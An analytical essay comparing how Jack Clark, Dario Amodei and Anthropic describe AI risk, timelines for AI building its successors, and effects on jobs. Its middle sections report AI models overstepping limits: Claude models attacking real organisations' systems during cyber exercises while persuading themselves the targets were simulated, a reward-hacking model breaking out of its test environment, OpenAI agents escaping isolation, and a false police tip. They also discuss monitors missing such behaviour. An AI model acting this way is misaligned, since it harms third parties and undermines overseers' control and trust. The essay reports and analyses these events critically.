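At The Curve, Clark said there was no difference between a language model and the program that steered its boat in circles for points. That program is the kind of single-minded system that Amodei says models have turned out not to be. Amodei used to like the example too, and by Clark's account he said in 2016 that it "explains the safety problem". By January 2026, he seems to have thought it explained only part of the problem. Developers mainly need to give models better rewards if models are like the boat program, but if models are more like characters, developers also have to think about what text models are trained on and which personality the training brings out.

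Clark also came closer to saying that trouble is inevitable. His claim that AI systems will "surely eventually" have their own ideas about their design is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that nobody can predict such outcomes from general reasoning. But Clark wasn't predicting that the systems would seize power, so the disagreement is small.

In his January essay, Amodei warned against "doomerism", which he defined as thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way" as well as believing that doom is inevitable. In his view, some people who became influential in 2023 and 2024 used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, which he thinks made a backlash certain.

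The second part of that description doesn't fit Clark, who had asked only for disclosure. The first part fits him better, since his story about turning on the light and finding real monsters does sound like science fiction. A lot of Amodei's essay does too. It opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, and its section on misalignment is headed with a line spoken by the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

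Clark has been less specific than Amodei about extinction. He didn't mention it in the speech, but later in the same newsletter issue he summarised an economic analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that included a scenario in which malevolent machines kill everyone. He recommended the analysis mainly for its graph, which he called the funniest he had seen in several years.

Clark (2026) was blunter in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*. He told his Oxford audience that "one can concoct plausible scenarios" in which AI kills everyone on the planet, though he didn't describe any. He also said it would be "hubris or insanity" to think that building AI carries no risk.

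In the same lecture, he called AI a "tool", though one he thought might become independent. This doesn't quite reverse his position in October, when he objected to people who say that AI is *just* a tool. But it suggests that he chose the word "creature" for one speech and doesn't need it to explain what he believes.

### What does a "low" risk mean?

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and "low" in the card for Opus 5.5 that September.

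In between, Anthropic had raised its assessment of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in a Risk Report that August, according to the investment site Webull. It had become less certain, but had not identified a new danger. It had seen models take misaligned actions to get through difficult tasks, and still thought this behaviour was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests, and added that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating.

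The rating therefore measures the chance of a catastrophe, so a model can misbehave quite often and still get a good rating. An earlier post on Anthropic's alignment science blog describes the kind of case that the Responsible Scaling Policy would require for more capable models. The company would have to identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and show that it had reduced them to an acceptable level. A model could count as low-risk because it isn't able to cause a catastrophe, because it seems aligned enough not to try, or because monitoring and other safeguards would catch and stop it.

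The "low" rating doesn't contradict Clark's fear, because it covers existing models as people currently use them, while Clark mostly fears where the technology is going. As models get more capable, Anthropic will be less able to argue that they can't do much harm. Clark made a similar distinction in his September 2026 radio interview with Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, when he said, "We're not saying that the threat to the world is here today," and called what had happened so far "warning shots".

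It would be hard to show later that the rating was wrong, because "low" isn't a number. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

### Three explanations in two months

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been doing exercises, built by an outside partner, that required them to break into a fictional target. The instructions told them they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration mistake. Anthropic had searched for such cases after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations had detected the intrusions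 themselves.

Anthropic first said that the incidents were better described as "harness and operational failure" than as an alignment failure, as quoted in noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. The harness is the software that connects a model to its test. Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise.

On 10 August, Congressman Greg Casar led a letter demanding answers from Anthropic. He and his colleagues wanted the logs, hearings and a full investigation. Anthropic replied on 24 August that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, later quoted this passage in a list of criticisms of the company.

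Another passage in the letter makes this hard to accept. Casar (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that Claude Mythos 5 correctly saw that, unless its surroundings were simulated, its next step would mean attacking a real target, but that it "nonetheless convinced itself" that they were. Casar replied on 2 September that a model that "reasons its way past its own correct conclusion" was exactly what had worried him. He also complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs and hadn't fully answered most of his questions.

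By then, the company had changed its explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, blamed a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues". One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company also admitted that "our models are not perfectly aligned".

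In September, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment that disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew part of the July explanation. The company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude had said.

Its researchers had re-run the Mythos 5 incident from various points, editing what the model saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to admit that it might be doing harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed the same evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but tended not to in the middle of a task.

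The other two models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no permission to attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it detected that it was on the real internet. Stopping may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most of the re-runs.

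Anthropic also found that, in every case of misbehaviour, a single copy of Claude was trying to solve the exercise it had been given. It did not try to hide what it did, work with other agents or pursue any other goal.

### Was it misalignment?

Most people who worry about misalignment would include dangerous behaviour in pursuit of an ordinary goal, and nobody intended Claude to attack strangers' computers. Anthropic's letter to Congress is just about defensible if misalignment only means having the wrong goals, since even the September assessment found no goals beyond the assigned task. But that narrower definition would make it hard to explain why Clark and Amodei cared so much about a boat whose only goal was to score points.

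The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, and Anthropic is probably right that nothing would have happened without it. But it doesn't explain what the models did there, or why one behaved better when researchers made the limits clearer while another barely changed.

Amodei's essays are a better guide to the incidents than the company's first two explanations. In April 2025, he warned that a model's outward behaviour is poor evidence of what is going on inside it, but in July 2026 Anthropic relied on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. In January 2026, he imagined a model that thinks it is in a video game and sets out to defeat everyone else. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the real internet was a simulation and kept attacking it. This was far less serious than Amodei's scenario, and the model's instructions had encouraged the mistake, but in both cases the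 model's false belief about its surroundings makes the harm seem acceptable.

The incidents also reverse the problem that worried Clark in 2025, when Claude often noticed that it was being tested. In 2026, the models wrote that they were in a test while they were acting in the real world. In both cases, a model's behaviour may depend on whether it thinks its actions have consequences, and developers can't be sure what it thinks.

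Clark's boat example explains the recklessness better. To study its causes, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could get a high score by cheating. The model became strongly motivated by scores, and in simulations it broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Anthropic's public models didn't go as far in the same simulations. This supports Clark's view that a badly chosen reward can still produce dangerous behaviour in a modern system.

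But rewards don't seem to explain everything. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, which didn't become more common during reinforcement learning. Amodei's personas might help explain it, since people also find reasons to believe what suits them, but Anthropic hasn't shown this. The brain scans he had hoped for weren't much help yet either, and only "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements might not match its internal state.

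These findings make the "low" rating less reassuring. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release tests hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. Some of its monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted that reasoning. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The rating therefore seems to depend more on safeguards and current models' capabilities than on confidence that the models will behave well.

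### What Clark meant by "in the wild"

Clark said in the radio interview that evidence of AI systems deceiving their operators or escaping from tests used to be "all academic". He added, "This year, we've seen these things occur in the wild." The article's example is the Hugging Face attack, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped from their isolated environments. The article doesn't mention Claude's incidents.

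Clark's description fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. The Claude models didn't need to escape because they already had internet access, and Anthropic found no sign that they had tried to hide anything. His remark is consistent with the company's statements by mid-September, when it had already admitted to alignment problems, but it would have been much harder to reconcile with the letter to Congress three weeks earlier.

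Anthropic disclosed more cases on 9 October. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Claude models had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they shouldn't have and got around restrictions on public data. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide in which it falsely claimed, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area".

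Anthropic considered these cases less severe than the earlier ones and said they had "minimal real-world impact". The White House described them as "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. The false tip comes close to the real-world evidence of deception that Amodei said in April 2025 was missing. But the model may have simply filled in a form with plausible text, without trying to mislead anyone.

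### How much of the difference is genre?

The table has one quotation from each source on each of the five points of comparison. Anthropic's quotations date from after the incidents, when it had much more to admit, so they don't show that it was franker than Clark or Amodei a year earlier.

| | Clark | Amodei | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words for the system | "a real and mysterious creature", October 2025 | "country of geniuses in a datacenter", January 2026 | "a single Claude instance", September 2026 |
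| Feelings | "I am also deeply afraid", October 2025 | "I can feel the pace of progress", January 2026 | "We are most concerned by the misalignment", September 2026 |
| Evidence | "signs of situational awareness have jumped", October 2025 | "misaligned behaviors like this have already occurred", January 2026 | "resampling experiments from different points in the incident transcripts", September 2026 |
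| Probability or date | "success isn't certain", October 2025 | "a measurable probability of happening", January 2026 | "low", August 2026, as reported by Webull |
| Remedy | "Force us to publish details on this", October 2025 | "Intervene as surgically as possible", January 2026 | "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing", September 2026 |

The differences in the first two rows are mostly due to genre. Clark was giving a speech to people he knew, while Anthropic was reporting on an investigation. Clark began with a child afraid of the dark, which would be a very odd way to begin an incident report. The company did express concern, but about a particular transcript. The evidence also differs less than it seems to, because Clark and Amodei both relied on Anthropic's own tests. None of the quotations in the fourth row includes a number, so readers can't tell whether Clark's fear, Amodei's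 "measurable probability" and the company's "low" refer to very different levels of risk.

Casar tried to force Anthropic to publish details, as Clark had invited people to do, and the company's first answer was poor. In September, it published the Mythos 5 transcript with an unflattering analysis and announced that METR would have wide access for an independent investigation, which was much closer to what Clark had asked for. It isn't clear how much the pressure from Congress helped, since Anthropic had mentioned plans for a METR review before Casar sent his second letter.

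The letter of 24 August is harder to explain by genre. Anthropic had good reasons to leave a founder's fears out of a letter to Congress, but it didn't have to argue, while its own investigation was still going on, that the incidents weren't evidence of misaligned goals. Calvin notes that Anthropic later walked the letter back. Amodei replied to Calvin's list of criticisms and agreed that some of the items were mistakes. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei also accepted that the letter "could have been handled better".

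## How soon did each expect AI to build its own successors?

In his October 2025 speech, Clark asked how far AI would get in designing its successors over the next year or two. In May 2026, he put the chance of AI building its successor by the end of 2028 at about 60%. Amodei has suggested earlier dates without giving odds. Anthropic's official paper on the subject, which Clark co-wrote, includes no date.

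### Clark's odds

In issue 455 of Import AI, on 4 May 2026, Clark forecast when AI would build its own successor. He defines this in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) as the point when "a frontier model is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". (A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time.) He didn't expect this in 2026. He gave it a 30% chance for 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. These figures imply that if it hadn't happened by the end of 2027, the chance of it happening in 2028 would be a little over 40%.

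People could disagree about whether the definition has been met. Early in the essay, Clark describes the event as AI that "could plausibly" build its successor, and a company might have such a model without ever letting it try. He also thought that someone could demonstrate the process on a smaller, cheaper model within a year or two, which would attract press coverage but wouldn't settle whether the forecast was right.

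Clark says he reached his view reluctantly and mostly from public information, so readers can check much of his evidence. A lot of it consists of test results that improved very quickly:

- On SWE-Bench, which asks AI to fix real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%.
- On CORE-Bench, which asks AI to reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.
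- On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, it rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.
- METR measures how long a task would take a skilled person if AI can complete it half the time. This rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026.
- On Anthropic's test of speeding up a small training program, the gain rose from 2.9 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A fourfold gain takes a person four to eight hours.

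Clark admits that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the overall trend. But in most of these tests, someone other than the AI has chosen the goal and there is a clear way to score the result. Looking at many tests together doesn't correct a flaw that most of them share. Clark raises this issue only for kernel design, which he says is unusually suitable for AI because the results are easy to check.

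The test closest to AI building its own successor is PostTrainBench, in which an AI agent trains a small model further to improve its scores. The best agents' versions scored 25% to 28%, while those made by professional researchers scored 51%. Clark rightly calls the agents' results "already quite meaningful", but training a small model further is much easier than building a frontier model from scratch.

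He thinks AI research is usually more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. Researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Ideas like the transformer, the design behind modern language models, come along only every few years. An AI with no original ideas could therefore still improve itself, though more slowly than one that had them.

Clark acknowledges that there is little evidence that AI can be original. Mathematicians tried a Google model on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, only one of which they considered interesting. He also finds it slightly discouraging that no AI has produced a more impressive insight in the ten years since AlphaGo's surprising Move 37. This lack of evidence is his main reason for putting the chance for 2027 at only 30%.

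The essay makes a good case that AI can do much of the engineering of building AI. It makes a weaker case that AI can decide what to build, and Clark leaves that question open. His odds seem reasonable as a personal judgement, but he doesn't show how he got from the evidence to 60% rather than, say, 40% or 80%.

He also draws too strong a conclusion from a possible delay. If AI hasn't built its own successor by the end of 2028, he says, we will have discovered a "fundamental deficiency" in the current approach to AI. But companies might run short of chips or electricity, or decide that letting a model train its successor is too dangerous. Either could cause a delay even if the technology has no such deficiency.

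The essay also connects the forecast to misalignment. Clark imagines an alignment method that is 99.9% accurate and supposes that each generation of AI passes its errors on to the next. Accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. The calculation assumes that errors build up at a constant rate and that nobody corrects them, so it isn't a prediction. But it shows why a fault that seems negligible in one model could matter a great deal if models build one another.

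### The Oxford lecture

Sixteen days after the essay, Clark gave a public lecture at Oxford with a list of dated predictions. He expected:

- by November 2026, AI that is good enough at biology to be "highly relevant" to both scientific progress and the spread of bioweapon risks
- in April 2027, a discovery by people and AI together that later wins a Nobel Prize
- in November 2027, companies that run themselves and earn tens of millions of dollars
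- in April 2028, two-legged robots doing useful work alongside tradespeople
- in December 2028, AI systems that can design their successors by themselves

The last prediction is consistent with the essay, but Clark gave the Oxford audience a date without any probabilities. His estimate in the essay left about a 40% chance that AI would not build its own successor by the end of 2028.

He also told them that self-building AI could arrive "within the next two years, and possibly sooner", meaning by May 2028. He compared it to a 3D printer that could print its own, finer print head without any outside technology. Because he said "could", the prediction is compatible with his other dates, but it probably left listeners with a more urgent impression than the essay would have.

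The first prediction is now due, but it is too vague to test well. AI was "highly relevant" to bioweapon risk a year earlier than Clark predicted, by the standard of the virology test he covered in April 2025. The Nobel prediction will take a long time to check, since the committees often wait decades to award a prize.

Some of the predictions were about Clark himself, and only he can really check them. He expected to make massive changes to his career in April 2027, mostly through discussions with an AI system, and by that November to be reading more science fiction written by AI than by people.

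Clark mainly argues in the lecture that people can either "explore the future" or "retreat from the present". Exploring means accepting that AI will keep improving, and working out what to do with it. People who retreat dismiss it and have to react later, as Clark thinks societies did with COVID.

Clark's example of exploring comes from his own newsletter. He had an AI system search the archive for everything he had written about automated AI research and graph the data in the papers. When he asked for 20 more, it read a few hundred papers and produced some graphs based on work he had never seen. He understood how much labour this saved because he had spent years making such graphs by hand.

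He also described returning to Anthropic in late February 2026 after three months of paternity leave. While he was away, some colleagues had stopped writing code and started managing Claude. He said the company felt more like one of 40,000 people than 4,000, and that people often slowed the AI systems down.

These examples show why someone might want to explore AI, but the choice between exploring it and dismissing it is too simple. A person can accept everything Clark says about AI progress and still conclude that nobody should build the next system, because they take seriously his statement that AI could plausibly kill everyone. Clark himself doesn't fit neatly into either category, because he said in the same lecture that slowing down would probably be good if it could be coordinated.

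### What the official paper left out

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Clark published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* through the Anthropic Institute. It covers the same subject as the May essay and adds figures from inside the company:

- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.
- In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.
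- In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would with no AI.
- Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, with another copy of Claude as the judge.

Favaro and Clark write that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code. They also write that the true effect in the March poll was probably smaller than staff thought.

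They also describe an experiment in which Claude agents worked on the AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

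The most informative experiment tested judgement, where Favaro and Clark say Claude is still well behind people. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had various models suggest a next step. Mythos Preview made a better suggestion than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

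The official paper is more guarded about dates than the newsletter. Its timeline has "20XX?" where Clark's essay has 2028, and it gives no probability. Favaro and Clark write that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

They describe three possible futures, in which progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people still set its direction, or AI builds its own successors. They think a stall is unlikely and that the evidence points toward the second future. Their list of reasons for a stall is more convincing than Clark's claim that failure would reveal a deficiency in the technology, because it includes shortages of chips and electricity.

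The paper's warnings about the consequences aren't much milder, though. Favaro and Clark warn that small alignment problems could compound from one model to the next "until we lose control of them". This is the same argument Clark makes about 99.9% accuracy, but without the calculation. They also reuse his examples of rare breakthroughs and his quotation from Thomas Edison about inspiration and perspiration.

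The two texts also shared contributors. Clark thanked eight people for feedback on the May essay, including Favaro and five people who also gave feedback on the June paper. Several people who worked on the company's version had therefore already read Clark's personal forecast. The main thing the June paper left out was the 60%, probably because an official paper would have made it Anthropic's forecast.

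*RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the paper. Both are plausible. Even with good caveats, figures showing that Claude makes engineers far more productive are useful to Anthropic, which sells Claude to engineers.

Favaro and Clark make one dated forecast. They report that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. If this continues, they say, tasks that take a person days could come within reach in 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the same trend would reach a full working year, or about 2,000 hours, around August 2028. Clark doesn't make this calculation, but it suggests why 2028 might seem plausible to him. It assumes more than two further years of steady exponential growth, and the system it projects would succeed at such tasks only half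 the time.

### Amodei's dates

Amodei usually forecasts "powerful AI", which he also calls a country of geniuses and which is a broader idea than AI that builds its own successors. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In his essays of April 2025 and January 2026, he still gave 2026 or 2027.

In the January essay, Amodei also wrote that AI might be only one or two years away from building its next generation autonomously, which would mean between early 2027 and early 2028. This sounds sooner than Clark's forecast, but the two may not have disagreed, since Amodei was saying when it might happen and Clark gave it a 30% chance for 2027.

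Anthropic's official documents haven't always been its most cautious statements. In March 2025, it wrote in recommendations to the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It cited *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had described the timing more tentatively.

By September 2026, Amodei was describing the process as already under way. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the first concern in his 12 September essay was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. By then, Anthropic had begun to measure this.

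The table lists the main forecasts in order.

| Speaker | Date | Event | When | Probability | Can anyone check it by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026 | None given | No, because he allowed for much later |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "Expect" | Partly; no clear sign of it yet |
| Amodei | April 2025 | Country of geniuses | 2026 or 2027 | None given | Not yet |
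| Amodei | January 2026 | AI autonomously builds the next generation | In one or two years | None given | Not yet |
| Clark | 4 May 2026 | Frontier model trains its successor | 2027 | 30% | Only that he didn't expect it in 2026 |
| Clark | 4 May 2026 | Frontier model trains its successor | By the end of 2028 | About 60% | No |
| Clark | 20 May 2026 | AI highly relevant to biology and bioweapon risk | November 2026 | None given | Due, but too vague |
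| Clark | 20 May 2026 | AI designs its successors | December 2028 | None given | No |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | AI completes tasks that take people days | 2026 | "Could", if the trend holds | Hardly, because METR's tests stop being reliable at about 16 hours |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | AI builds its successors | "20XX?" | None given | No |

Clark's May forecast is the easiest to judge him on later because it gives both a probability and a deadline. But a 60% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen.

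### A quarter of the work, but not twice the speed

On 17 September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the figure is based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads", the second-highest level, means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

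According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records. Anthropic also noted that its own models had made the ratings. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be a measurement error, but the exact share is less certain.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold that the company meets if AI-driven research produces two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Anthropic hadn't yet found that it had reached that pace. In its August risk report, it said the acceleration was still less than twofold. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the following month, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

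Both findings can be true because the index measures who does the work, while the threshold concerns how fast the models improve. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. That estimate leaves out the work Claude speeds up without leading and the time people spend checking what it does.

Checking AI agents' work takes a lot of time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much the company gets out of its agents.

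More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress either. METR's Thomas Kwa has analysed the eightfold figure, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. If a researcher used to spend half the day coding and can't speed up the other half, useful code can at most double, however fast Claude writes it. An eightfold increase therefore probably means that the other work also got faster, or that much of the extra code contributes little to research. One person discussing Kwa's post said they tested more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

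Faster research also shows up in test scores only once it has produced new models. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of the research to leading a quarter of it.

### The November reversal

Anthropic's position changed on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had happened before and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold.

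Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen current models do. The policy allows this, with good reason, because a company that waits for proof in its test scores may act too late. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much faster they would make its research, or when. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says that Anthropic didn't think that model had met the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

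METR had published its own findings on 5 November. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's main capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

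They also found that staff with access to the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the doubling in model progress. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and doing their own tasks faster may not help much if they still have to wait for experiments or for one another.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation METR offered is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

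Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

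The August risk report shows why the redactions matter. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one set of figures. "Less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but readers of the public version would hardly have guessed how close to two the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

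Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, giving her personal view that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. She works at METR but wasn't involved in the report. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which would be much sooner than Clark expected in May.

Ben Horowitz, cofounder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was more sceptical. In October, he said that four conditions for models to build improved successors remained unmet, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). He had a reason to play down the prospect, because his business partner, Marc Andreessen, was helping to fund opposition to AI regulation. But Horowitz was probably right about the present. METR found that people still controlled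 the research and used AI mostly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

METR's doubling also applies to "well-specified tasks", in which someone has already decided what the AI should do. It is much weaker evidence of whether AI can choose the right research problem. Clark gave 2027 only a 30% chance because he doubted that AI was creative enough for research.

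## Did Clark and Amodei agree about jobs and growth?

Amodei was mostly the more alarmed of the two about the economy, despite the alarm in Clark's speech about creatures in the dark. Amodei warned of mass unemployment, while Clark kept saying that AI would take longer to change the economy than people thought. Then in October 2026, Clark told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers that the singularity had begun, and that US output could grow by more than 40% in four years.

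### What Clark told Tyler Cowen

The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Clark at Anthropic on 28 March 2025. According to the summary published with Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), Clark expected AI to produce economic growth of 3–5%, not the 20–30% "touted by techno-optimists". The summary doesn't name the optimists, so it doesn't establish that Amodei forecast the higher range.

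Clark was cautious because of what he expected to happen after powerful AI arrived. Four days earlier, Clark (2025) had written in *Import AI 405* that it would arrive soon, "likely during this Presidential Administration", which ends in January 2029. Amodei was then saying 2026 or 2027, so their dates overlapped.

Clark thought the strongest legal obstacles would probably be in health care, because of the rules on personal data. When his baby bumps their head, he asks Claude for reassurance while he phones the advice nurse. But he can't pass Claude's assessment to Kaiser Permanente, his health provider, and has to go through a person to get a prescription. He expected some future jobs to consist of "laundering" information from AI into human systems that aren't set up to receive it.

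Other obstacles had more to do with what people want. Customers like dealing with people, and Anthropic sent people to sell Claude even though Claude could probably have written the sales pitch. Clark guessed AGI would affect gardening last. He thought large, established companies might resist AI more than governments would. He also saw a "high chance" of a political movement that would try to "freeze a load of human jobs in bureaucratic amber", especially if AI companies and their customers couldn't point to enough examples of good transitions.

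Most of these obstacles would slow job losses as well as growth. A hospital that can't accept Claude's assessment still needs the nurse. Clark's growth forecast therefore already implied slower job losses than Amodei described later that year.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

In 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 20% within five years. He later included mass unemployment in the fourth of the five dangers he described in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

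Clark discussed this with the journalist Derek Thompson in an interview released on 27 March 2026. The podcast version was titled *Anthropic Thinks AI Might Destroy the Economy. It’s Building It Anyway*. According to the news site Claw Times, Clark said that mass unemployment was "a choice that we can make". The site presented this as a direct contradiction of Amodei.

Clark and Amodei may not have disagreed. Amodei was saying what AI could do to jobs, and Clark was saying that society could decide whether to let it. Clark did soften the message, though, because calling the outcome a choice makes it sound more avoidable than a figure like 20% does. He also didn't specify who "we" meant. A company whose competitors are all automating may feel it has little choice, so in practice Clark must mostly mean governments. A year earlier, he had told Cowen that governments' attempts to protect jobs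 would probably follow "the chaotic winds of political forces".

In June, Clark and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, appeared on Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots. A host asked why economic life still felt so normal. McCrory answered that AI needs a lot of background information about a business before it can do complicated work there, and that people take time to adopt new tools. So far, he said, AI had mainly made skilled workers more productive, though it might be on its way to replacing them.

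Clark agreed that the economy is very big and takes a lot to move. But he couldn't reconcile the changes he had seen inside Anthropic "with the world staying normal for long", according to The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*.

Clark also expects the wider economy to go through a cycle in which AI speeds up one step, the next step fails, and people move over to repair it. This happened at Anthropic when engineers began producing eight times as much code and broke the system that checks new code and adds it to the rest. The engineers then all worked on fixing that system. This is a better argument against sudden mass unemployment than his remark about choice, because here he says what the displaced people would be doing. The argument works only as long as people are better than AI at fixing whatever breaks.

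Anthropic's official position that month was milder than Amodei's. In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations "have seen weaker employment growth". Amodei was worried about these workers, but slower hiring is much less severe than losing half the jobs. The company did add that AI might become a general substitute for human labour, and that the main challenge would be to share the gains widely.

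In July, McCrory argued in a post on X that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, saw a "sharp tension" with Amodei's warnings. There is some tension, but McCrory was describing the present, and Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030. A year with no visible effect makes the steepest version of that forecast less likely but doesn't rule it out.

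Clark gave his clearest statement in September, in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). He said AI would get "really, really good", but "it will make its way into the economy more slowly". NPR placed him between AI experts, who tend to expect AI to spread quickly, and economists, who are generally more cautious. He also said that if growth did take off, the extra tax revenue would let policymakers help displaced workers on a scale "unimaginable today".

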